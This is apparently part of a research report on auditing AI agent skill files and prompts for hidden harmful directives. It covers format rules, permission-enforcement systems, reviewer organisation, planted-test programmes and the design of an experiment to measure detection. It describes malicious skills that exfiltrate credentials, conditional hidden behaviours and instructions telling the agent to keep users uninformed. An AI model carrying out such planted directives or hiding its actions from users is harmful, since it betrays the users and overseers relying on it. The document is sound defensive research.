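An attacker can revise a skill until it passes a scanner, but a marketplace or a company can also set rules for how people write skills in the first place. Some rules would make a harmful line harder to hide, or at least quicker to check. Eight properties seem worth asking for:

| Property | Why it should help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every character is visible | The reader and the model get the same text | Tested with software |
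| Nothing comes from elsewhere | The reader can see everything the agent will load | Argued |
| The text is short | There are fewer lines to check | Argued, with some evidence against |
| Each sentence gives one instruction | No instruction hides inside another | Tested for understanding and recall |
| Conditions are stated openly | The reader knows when a step applies and can test it | Argued |
| The file declares its purpose and permitted actions | The reader can check each line against them | Enforcement tested on agents |
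| Unusual instructions come with a reason | The reader gets a claim to verify | Argued, with some evidence against |
| Nothing asks the agent to keep the user uninformed | Honest skills rarely need this | Argued from real malicious skills |

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have run the direct test, which would be to plant the same directive in two versions of a file and compare how many people find it in each.

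### Visible, fixed and short

Software can enforce the first property almost completely. Programs such as Murray's PhantomLint can already find hidden text in PDFs, and plain text is easier to check. The scanner that Pandey and colleagues used has four fixed rules for finding invisible characters, passwords written into the file, commands that download and run a program in one step, and binary files that people can't read. Programmers call a tool that applies such rules before human review a *linter*. A linter for prompts could also reject a file with no declared purpose or flag sentences that contain two commands. Nobody seems to have published measurements of whether people review linted prompts more accurately.

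Strictly enforcing the second property would mean banning outside components, which would exclude 2,871 (46%) of the skills that Pandey and colleagues profiled. A milder rule would let authors use outside components but require them to name the exact version. Almost none of those 2,871 skills would currently meet this rule, since 99% left at least one component without a fixed version. In addition, 75 of them relied on a host that someone else could take over.

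The main file should also mention every other file in the folder. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration, but no file in these skills mentions the script. Their test runs never triggered it, and a reader who opened only the files mentioned in the main file would miss it too.

Short texts take less time to read, but they can still mislead, as the winning program in the Underhanded C Contest did. Cutting explanations can also make a text harder to follow. *Beyond Readability* tested two medical documents that researchers had rewritten to be more coherent. One, a set of notes from a doctor's visit, grew from 326 words to 1,219, yet readers did better with the longer version. The rewriting helped much less with the other document, a description of a clinical trial. A limit on the number of instructions therefore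 makes more sense than a limit on the number of words.

### What makes prose hard to follow

The best evidence on wording comes from contracts. In 2022, the cognitive scientists Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson found that contracts had more mid-sentence definitions, rare words, passive verbs and unusual capital letters than other kinds of writing, such as newspapers and film scripts. They then changed these features in contract excerpts while keeping the meaning the same, and tested how well people understood and remembered each version. The two experiments had 184 participants, according to the abstract reprinted in *A Comparative Corpus Analysis Tells Us Nothing We Don’t Already Know*.

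People without legal training typically recalled about 38% of the original contract language and between 45% and 50% of the plain version, according to MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese*. Definitions placed mid-sentence caused the most difficulty. In the study, a 47-word sentence about severance pay had a 22-word clause between the subject and its verb, so the reader had to remember how the sentence began until the verb arrived. Putting the definition in its own sentence removes the problem. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that replacing rare words also helped, such as using "tenant" for "lessee", but passive verbs and capital letters made no difference to how hard the text was.

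*What did I sign?*, an earlier experiment by the same group, found that people with more language experience understood more overall, but legal wording reduced their comprehension about as much as everyone else's.

In 2023 the researchers repeated the test with lawyers, 105 of them according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. The lawyers recalled about 45% of the legal versions and just over 50% of the plain ones. A separate group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain contracts as equally enforceable and better overall.

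Some of this difference may come from the choice of passages. Adams points out in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* that one passage contained "inter se", which appeared in only 21 of the contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days. More than 9,000 contained "hereunder". If the other passages were as extreme, the experiment overstates how much ordinary contracts would gain from rewriting. But Adams, who writes manuals on contract drafting, also thinks the "plain" versions could have been much plainer, which would make the experiment understate the gain.

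These experiments measured understanding and memory, but a reader can fully understand an instruction to make a backup without wondering where the backup goes. The recall figures still matter for auditing, because a reader has to remember the purpose stated in line 2 to judge whether line 60 fits it. Even lawyers reading plain English forgot nearly half of what they had read. Keeping the stated purpose in view while checking each line is therefore probably safer than relying on clear writing and memory.

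The results also support giving each instruction its own sentence, because readers cope worst with what comes in the middle of a sentence. *Written Informed Consent*, a study of medical consent forms, cites other research in which splitting a sentence with several ideas into sentences with one idea each made the text easier to understand.

A tangled sentence is not evidence of bad intent. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024), 200 people without special training wrote either a law against a crime or a story about someone committing it. Another 80 wrote either a law or an unofficial description of one for foreign visitors. Both times, the laws had more clauses embedded in the middle of sentences than the other texts. People seem to write this way when they want to sound official, and people who write system prompts may do the same. A reviewer can reasonably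 ask for such a sentence to be rewritten without accusing anyone.

### Restricting the language itself

A *controlled natural language* goes further than plain style by restricting an ordinary language to a limited grammar and a vocabulary of words with fixed meanings. A well-known example is Simplified Technical English, which the aerospace industry uses for maintenance manuals. It has about 900 approved general words, most with one meaning and one part of speech. "Follow", for instance, means only "come after", so writers have to tell mechanics to "obey" an instruction. An instruction sentence may have at most 20 words and normally only one command. If the command depends on a condition, the condition comes first.

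Skill files would be easier to audit if they stated the condition for each action explicitly. Some of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed had hidden behaviours that occurred only under certain conditions. An instruction to share a file "where appropriate" also has a condition, but nobody can tell what it is. With "If the user approves, send the summary", a reviewer knows to test the skill both with and without the user's approval.

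Restricting the language of instructions rules out some useful ones. Many skills ask the agent to use judgement, for example to match a customer's tone or to decide which of two conflicting sources is better. An author could replace such an instruction with a list of cases, but the list would be longer and would still miss some. Specialist terms are also hard to replace. *Readable Contracts, part 2* warns that replacing a legal term with everyday words can introduce risk or take many more words. But the same article cites a study that found courts had interpreted or defined only 3% of the words in a standard property contract, so fairly few terms may need protecting. Simplified Technical English accommodates specialist terms by letting writers add technical names and verbs.

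A bigger limitation is that the model may not use the official dictionary's fixed meanings, even if the author and the human reader do, because it learned from ordinary English. A controlled language could therefore reduce misunderstandings between people and still leave some doubt about what the agent will do.

### A declared scope

Most of the recent work on skill formats concerns declared permissions. The description at the top of a skill is supposed to state its purpose, but Li et al. (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, point out that no mechanism checks whether the instructions below it stay within that purpose. On phones, an app declares what it needs and the operating system blocks everything else. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that skills should work the same way, so that a weather skill couldn't read private email. Given the problems phones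 had with permissions, it also suggests making them specific, understandable and tied to observable behaviour.

The field that skills have now is a poor substitute. Pandey and colleagues found that 59% of declarations left something out, 39% listed tools the skill didn't need (some did both), and only 22% matched what the skill could do. Skill authors most often left out the ability to run commands and to use the network, which a reviewer would particularly want to know about. The field also has no entry for access to passwords and keys. The exact percentages are less certain than the general mismatch, because they depend on a model's reading of each skill and the company that built the scanner also did the study.

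Having a model write the list of permissions wouldn't solve the problem by itself. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a test in which coding agents often left out permissions that a task needed and included ones it didn't need. The right list can also depend on the task. *SkillScope* (2026) describes skills whose access is reasonable for one request and excessive for another. A declaration such as "may send the finished summary to the project channel" therefore gives a reader much more to check than "may use the network."

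Pandey and colleagues propose that someone other than a skill's author should work out what each version can do and publish a signed profile with the evidence. They haven't built this system, and they say its usefulness to users or reviewers "requires evaluation". In the meantime, they suggest marketplaces look for dangerous combinations of capabilities. In their sample, 397 skills (6%) could both reach credentials and send data over the network, which they consider few enough to read by hand. On a marketplace the size of ClawHub, which has more than 67,000 skills, the same share would be over 4,000, so moderators would still need a way to rank them.

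Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, built a system that enforces the declaration. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each skill comes with a list of the permissions it needs.
2. When the agent loads the skill, the software turns this list into rules for the session and denies anything that the rules don't allow.
3. Before each action, the software works out which permissions the action requires. For a typed command, a small model examines the command and any script it runs.
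4. If the action is sensitive, the user can approve it once, approve it for the whole session or refuse it.

The researchers tested SkillGuard with three coding agents against the attacks in Schmotz and colleagues' benchmark. The success rate fell from 35.3% to 20.7% for attacks that depend on context, and from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious attacks. Two of the agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before, and the third completed slightly fewer. Processing costs rose by about a quarter.

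That is an improvement, but about half of the obvious attacks that would otherwise have succeeded still did, as did nearly 60% of the others. Pan and colleagues conclude that some permissions are too broad and that the riskiest ones need lists of approved targets. If a skill may send data anywhere, for example, the software won't stop it from sending data to an attacker. None of their four research questions was about human review, so the results don't show whether a permission list helps a person find a hidden directive.

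Outsiders reading published system prompts, such as those that xAI promised for Grok, could more easily decide which lines are bad if they also had a statement of what the prompt is supposed to do. Nobody seems to have measured how often outsiders catch harmful directives in published prompts.

### Reasons and requests for silence

A specific reason for an unusual instruction gives the reader something to verify. If a skill sends files to a server "because the finance department keeps its archive there", someone can ask the finance department whether that is true. A reason like "for reliability" is much less useful because it is too vague to disprove.

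Reasons can also make a reader less careful. *Whispering sweet nothings*, a review of how salespeople undermine home loan disclosures, notes that an explanation often convinces people even if it explains nothing. It cites an experiment in which someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. An empty reason worked about as well as a real one for a small favour, but didn't help with a larger request. A format that requires reasons should therefore make writers name a fact that the reviewer can check, and the reviewer should reject the instruction if the fact is false.

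A ban on secrecy instructions is easier to apply. Liu and colleagues counted 24 instructions to keep quiet. Even if each came from a different skill, a ban would have caught only 15% of their malicious skills, and attackers who knew about it could drop these lines. But a theft is harder to carry out if the agent may mention it to the user. The ban needs an exception for honest authors who don't want the agent to describe every routine step. A workable rule might let authors limit how much the agent says unprompted, but never let them forbid it to answer a question or ask for permission.

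### One line, rewritten

Consider a harmless skill that an office might use:

> **Meeting summary.** Summarises meeting notes for the team.
>
> Read the notes the user names and write a one-page summary, which you should share in the project channel together with any related files the team may find useful, and list the action items at the end.

The author only wants to be helpful. But "any related files" could include a salary spreadsheet or a draft contract, and the phrase is in the middle of a long sentence about something else. The stated purpose doesn't settle whether sharing those files is acceptable, because "for the team" could cover almost anything. Here is the same skill with a declared scope and one instruction per sentence:

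> **Purpose:** Summarise one set of meeting notes.
> **May read:** The notes file that the user names.
> **May write:** One summary file in the same folder.
> **May send:** The summary, to the project channel, after the user approves it.
> **Not allowed:** Anything else.
>
> 1. Read the notes file that the user names.
> 2. Write a summary of up to one page.
> 3. List the action items at the end of the summary.
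> 4. Ask the user to approve the summary.
> 5. If the user approves, send the summary to the project channel.
> 6. Send any related files to the project channel.

The rewritten skill is about twice as long, but a reviewer can now check what each line has the agent read, write and send. Lines 1 to 5 fit the scope. Line 6 breaks it twice, because the agent may read only the notes file and send only the summary. The reviewer can see this without guessing what the author meant or imagining how somebody could abuse the line. Software that enforced the scope would also block line 6.

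The author can now delete line 6 or widen the scope. If the author changes "May send" to "any file in the project folder", the reviewer will see that a skill for summarising notes may send out whole folders, and can ask why.

If the meeting was about salaries, the summary is confidential, but the format still allows line 5 to send it to the whole channel. The only safeguard is the user's approval, which fails if the user doesn't think about who reads the channel.

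### Attackers can follow the format too

A tidy file can give false assurance. An attacker can also write short sentences, declare a modest purpose and give sensible reasons. Some already do something similar. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, one publisher's 85 skills all assured users that their credentials would stay private. A reader who sees a neat list of permissions may also check the rest of the file less carefully than they would check a messy one.

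A skill's description can mislead the agent as well. Schmotz and colleagues measured how often three models carried out planted instructions that could be legitimate in some settings. A security policy prohibiting the action cut the rate from 46.8% to 26.1%, but when the attacker also controlled one sentence of the skill's description, the rate under the same policy was 43.7%. Nobody ran this test on people, but a human reviewer who judges each line against the description would be relying on text that the attacker wrote.

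This is a strong argument against declarations that nothing enforces. When software enforces them, it blocks a theft that needs undeclared access, so an attacker has to show the reader the access the skill needs. The false credential backup that Etteib and colleagues found would have to list private keys under "May read" and a server under "May send". Both entries would fit a backup's stated purpose, so the format wouldn't expose the theft, but it would put the server's address at the top of the file, where the reader could look up who owns it.

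The format does almost nothing to help auditors find wording with unforeseen effects. Grok's instruction to match the tone of a post would satisfy every property in the table, and so would a prompt with a few synonyms chosen to favour a brand. A list of permitted actions doesn't help with either, because answering users is what a chatbot is supposed to do.

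## How should a review be organised and its reliability measured?

Software engineers also have to find problems in prose. Before anyone writes a large program, a team usually writes a requirements document describing what the program must do, and reviewers search it for errors, gaps and contradictions. In the 1990s, researchers ran experiments on how to organise these reviews. The results are useful evidence on how several people should share the reading of one text. The detection rates are only weak evidence about disguised directives, because the errors were either honest mistakes or planted imitations of ordinary ones.

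### Giving each reader a different job

In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared three ways of reading. The 48 participants were graduate students in teams of three. Each person read alone for up to two hours, then met with their team to agree on a list of faults.

- *Ad hoc* readers got a list of fault types and no other help.
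- *Checklist* readers got detailed questions based on that list, the same ones for everybody.
- *Scenario* readers each got a step-by-step procedure for one class of fault. One team member looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous ones.

Scenario teams found 51% of the known faults on average, and the other teams found 35%. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers in a follow-up also titled *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. The professionals found 38% of the faults with scenarios and 21% with the other methods. People found more with scenarios even though the scenarios covered only about half of the faults on the checklist. Professionals with a checklist found only 16%, and those with only the list of fault types found about 25%, but each of these two figures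 is an average of just four inspections.

The team meetings produced no measurable net gain. They found a few new faults (4–5% of the total), but the teams also left out a few that a member had already found (about 7%). Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked the finder out of reporting a fault, or that the finder forgot the details. For skill files, this is a reason to keep a flag raised by one reader until somebody has checked the facts, instead of putting it to a vote.

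In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues tried a different division of labour with professional developers at NASA. Each reader took the role of someone who would later use the document. The tester wrote a test for each requirement, the designer drafted a design, and the user wrote a manual. As they worked, they answered questions such as whether another requirement would call for a similar test but give a contradictory result.

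Twelve people took part in 1994 and 14 others in 1995. They read two general documents, about a cash machine and a parking garage, and two about NASA's own flight software, all with planted defects. The researchers then pooled the lists of every possible group of three readers to see what a team would have found:

| Run and documents | One reader, usual method | One reader, assigned role | Three readers, usual method | Three readers, assigned roles |
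|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, general | 21% | 25% | 44% | 53% |
| 1994, NASA | 14% | 13% | 30% | 31% |
| 1995, general | 25% | 32% | 48% | 62% |
| 1995, NASA | 47% | 51% | 79% | 85% |

In 1995, teams with roles had a statistically significant advantage on both kinds of document. In 1994, their advantage on the general documents was significant at the 10% level but narrowly missed the usual 5%, and they had almost no advantage on the NASA documents. Everyone used their usual method first and their assigned role two days later, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Readers with more years of experience in a role did no better in it.

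Other researchers had mixed results. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, found no advantage for scenarios, though they confirmed meetings didn't help. Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues (2004), in *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project*, compared roles with a checklist in two groups of Brazilian students. Both groups did better with roles on one document, but one group did better with the checklist on the other.

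The evidence fairly consistently favours having reviewers read separately without a meeting, but the evidence for assigning them roles is weaker. Roles take little effort to try, however, and suit skill files quite well. One reader could list every place the skill sends data and look up who owns each one. Another could write a test for every condition in the text. A third could describe in plain words what the skill will do on the user's computer and ask whether the user would agree to it. These tasks require more than a general impression that the file looks fine.

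### What another reader adds

If readers missed things independently, it would be easy to calculate the value of a second or third one. In the 1995 run, a single reader using the usual method found 24.6% of the defects in the general documents. Three independent readers should then find

$$1 - (1 - 0.246)^3 \approx 57\%$$

The pooled lists actually contained 48%. The same calculation overestimates every team result in the table by three to nine percentage points. Some defects are hard for everybody to find, so the second reader tends to miss the same ones as the first. In all four comparisons, the overestimate was slightly smaller when readers had assigned roles, as one would expect if readers with different roles miss different defects, but the differences are too small to prove much.

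Shared blind spots could matter more for disguised directives, because some can't be recognised from the text at all. Suppose that a reader finds half of the disguised directives, and that one directive in five is beyond every reader, perhaps because the file doesn't reveal who owns a server. The reader must then be finding 62.5% of the rest. If each reader also wrongly flags 5% of harmless files, and a flag from any one of them stops a file, the results are:

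| Readers | Found if misses are independent | Found if one in five is beyond everyone | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 69% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 76% | 14% |
| 5 | 97% | 79% | 23% |

The second reader adds 19 points, while the fourth and fifth together add only about four and keep raising the number of false alarms. The last column assumes that false alarms are independent, and its figures would be lower if readers tended to flag the same harmless files. After two or three readers, it makes more sense to add a different kind of check than another reader. Those two or three need to work separately, because a reader who has seen a colleague's approval is no longer an independent check.

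### Planted tests as routine

Moderators can't learn from ordinary work what share of hidden directives they catch, because a file with a missed directive looks just like a harmless one until somebody gets hurt. Airport screeners have the same problem with weapons and explosives, so many airports use *threat image projection*, which inserts pictures of these items into the X-ray images of real luggage. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea of planting signals to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

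At the European airport that Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, it worked like this:

1. Software added a stored image of a threat, at a random position, to 2.9% of the bags.
2. The screener either cleared the bag or pressed a button to report a threat.
3. The system immediately told a screener who pressed the button whether the threat was a planted one. If it was, the screener had to examine the bag again without it.
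4. The system recorded a hit or a miss.

Over four years, this produced almost 1.2 million results from 728 screeners. The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items, and Buser and colleagues compared the two kinds of test. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of catching a real item. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images, so a score of 90% on planted images doesn't mean that a screener would stop 90% of real threats.

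A planted image can be too easy to spot if it looks fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) report that about one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimated that without the badly aligned images, the miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The problem might be worse for planted directives, because a line written by one person can stand out in style in a file written by another.

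Reviewers may also come to recognise test items they have seen before. The average score at the airport in Buser's study rose over the four years, either because the screeners improved or because they recognised the stored images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, and the researchers recommend replacing more of the easy ones when the average approaches 90%. A marketplace would also need a steady supply of new directives.

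The airport data show that planted tests can measure performance. Airports also plant threats to make screeners better at finding real ones, but the data don't show whether this works, because all the screeners had planted images and there was no comparison group. Planting is meant to offset people's tendency to miss rare threats by making threats more frequent. If 0.3% of skills were harmful and a marketplace planted another 3%, its moderators would meet a harmful file about once in 30 instead of once in 330. However, a moderator might relax after catching a planted file, and Buser and colleagues warn that screeners can wrongly assume a bag is safe once they know it has no planted threat.

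Scoring individual moderators reliably would take months. In psychology, a score's *reliability* is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences and not luck. The airport needed an average of 125 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. It needed 214 to reach 0.8, the recommended minimum if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. A moderator who reads 50 skills a day, 3% of them planted as tests, would need about four months to reach 125 tests and seven to reach 214. A team of ten would collect 100 results in seven working days, enough to estimate the team's hit rate to within about ten percentage points.

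The planted files need to be harmless, with dead addresses and software that withdraws them before publication whatever the moderator decides. The people in charge should agree to the tests beforehand. The Linux maintainers had no chance to do this with the University of Minnesota's patches. The marketplace should also plant some strange-looking files that it knows are safe, so that it can measure false alarms. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate because the airport's system reported only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

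### Checks that reading can't replace

Five other checks cover some of what readers miss, and each has gaps of its own:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare versions line by line | Any change from a trusted earlier version | Harm that was there from the start |
| Fix the approved version | Changes made after the review | Harm that the reviewer approved |
| Trace who wrote each line | Impostors and unauthorised edits | Stolen accounts and dishonest authors |
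| Run the agent in isolation, with and without a suspect line | Harmful behaviour, however innocent the wording | Behaviour that the test conditions don't trigger |
| Limit the agent's permissions | Nothing, but it blocks actions outside the limits | Harm that needs only permitted access |

A line-by-line comparison works best when few lines have changed, as in the altered presentation skill. An attacker can hide the important change among harmless ones by rewording the whole file in the same update. A marketplace could discourage this by treating any update that changes, say, a fifth of the lines as a new skill that needs a full review. The comparison should use the stored characters rather than the displayed page, which doesn't show invisible text.

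A *hash function* produces the digital fingerprint that identifies an approved version. It turns the approved files into a short string of characters, and changing a single letter in the files produces a different string. The hash has to cover the scripts and any saved web pages as well as the main file. The drawback is that honest corrections, including urgent security fixes, also have to wait for approval.

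Tracing authorship can show whether the person who wrote a line was authorised to write it, which the text alone can't show. A version history records which account added each line and when, and a digital signature shows that whoever published the file held a particular secret key. According to xAI, somebody changed Grok's prompt without authorisation in May 2025, and software that accepted only changes signed by a second employee could have stopped it. But a signature doesn't show what the signer intended, and the publisher of the 85 imitation skills could have signed every one of them.

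#### Testing a suspect line

An isolated test needs an agent with fake files and passwords, and a record of everything the agent reads, changes and sends. The tester gives the agent a realistic task several times, then removes the suspect line from its instructions and repeats the task as many times. If the agent contacts a strange server only when the line is present, the line is very probably the cause.

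The number of runs needed depends on how often the line causes harm. If it does so in one run out of five, 14 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, because 0.8 multiplied by itself 14 times is about 0.04. If it does so in one run out of 20, the tester needs 59 runs. More runs are needed when the line only makes an existing behaviour more common. For example, to notice that a line raises the share of answers recommending a brand from 10% to 20%, the tester needs about 200 answers with the line and 200 without it.

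This is the only one of the five checks that directly addresses wording whose effects nobody can foresee. It can still mislead if two lines have the same effect, because the behaviour continues when the tester removes either one. The tester should also try removing whole paragraphs. If the test finds no harmful behaviour, that result applies only to the conditions tested.

#### Making a miss less costly

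Limiting an agent's permissions can reduce the harm from directives that no one catches. An agent that summarises meetings doesn't need the user's private keys, and if they are kept on another machine, a missed directive can't make the agent steal them. An agent that works on a copy of the project folder can't destroy the original. A password that expires after an hour is less useful to a thief than a permanent one. These limits don't help when the harmful action uses the same access as the legitimate task, as when an email assistant copies messages to a stranger, or when the harm is in the answer itself.

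A review takes the least effort if software checks for invisible characters, compares versions and verifies signatures before anyone starts reading. Two people with different jobs can then read what is left separately and pass any doubtful lines to a tester. The permission limits should apply even to files that nobody doubted.

### Designing the missing experiment

We still don't know how often an alert reader catches a hidden directive. An experiment to measure this would need professional participants, such as security engineers, marketplace moderators and developers who review code. The researchers would tell them that some files contain instructions meant to harm the user, but not how many. Pay should depend on avoiding false alarms as well as catching directives, because otherwise participants would have an incentive to flag anything that looks odd.

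Each file should be a real skill in two versions, one with a disguised directive in visible text and the other with a harmless addition of the same length, in the same place and style. Without the harmless addition, readers could score well by noticing that somebody had inserted a line. Riz à Porta and colleagues used a similar design with X-ray images, showing each image with the threat to some screeners and without it to others, so that nobody saw both. The test should exclude invisible text and outside content, because finding them would depend on the reader's tools.

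Several people should write the directives, because reviewers would soon learn one writer's habits. An underhanded-prompt contest, if anyone held one, would be a good source. The researchers should confirm that an agent carries out each directive and that people who know the answer agree it is harmful. They should examine the harmless versions just as closely. The cash-machine and parking-garage documents had 29 and 27 planted defects in the NASA experiment, but the versions that Fabbri and colleagues used had 37 and 32. If some of the additional defects had been there all along, the NASA experiment would have counted correct reports of them as false alarms.

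A hit should count only if the reader points to the planted line, because some people in the code experiments mistook an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Readers should also rate how suspicious each file is, so that the researchers can calculate an AUROC.

#### How many reviewers

Suppose that half of the reviewers work alone and the other half get a language model's report on each file, and that the researchers want to be able to tell a hit rate of 50% from one of 70%. By the usual standard, they accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing one that is. The number of judgements of harmful files in each group is then

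$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25 + 0.21)}{0.04} \approx 91$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two hit rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 20% risk. Telling a hit rate of 50% from one of 60% would take about 384 judgements per group.

A test with 91 reviewers in each group becomes expensive when the harmful files have to be rare. At a base rate of 2%, close to the highest published count, a reviewer has to read an average of 50 files to come across one harmful one. If each reviewer reads 50 files at ten minutes per file, each group needs about 760 hours. At $100 an hour, the two groups together would cost about $150,000. The same test at a base rate of 0.1% would cost about $3 million, so 2% is probably the most realistic rate anyone can afford. The number of harmful files should vary between reviewers,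 with an average of one, so that people don't stop looking after they find the first.

Rarity does have one benefit. Each group would make almost 4,500 judgements of harmless files, enough to measure the false-alarm rate quite precisely.

The calculation treats all directives as equally hard to find, which they certainly aren't. In the phishing research, the share of people who recognised an email ranged from 15% to 85%, depending on the email. The experiment should therefore use at least 30 different directives and show the same ones to both groups. With only three or four, the result could depend mostly on which ones the researchers chose.

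Running the model alone on the same files would cost very little and would show whether the people add anything. The directives that the model misses matter most here. If it missed 40% of the directives, only about 36 of the 91 judgements in the assisted group would involve one it had missed. The estimate of how often people catch these would then have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so researchers who care most about this question would need a larger group.

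#### A cheaper first step

A version in which half of the files are harmful could come first. Each reviewer would read 12 files, six of them harmful. Six judgements by one person are worth less than six by different people, because some reviewers are better than others. The correction is to multiply the sample size by

$$1 + (m - 1)r$$

where *m* is the number of harmful files per reviewer and *r* is the correlation between one person's results. With a correlation of 0.2, which is a guess, the sample doubles to 182 judgements. That takes 31 reviewers per group and about 62 hours of reading, less than a tenth of what the realistic version needs.

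People would probably catch a larger share of harmful directives in this version than at work, because they would come across harmful files more often. If alert professionals caught only 30% of disguised directives under such favourable conditions, there would be little reason to pay for the expensive version. If they caught 90%, it would be well worth finding out how far that rate falls when harmful files are rare.
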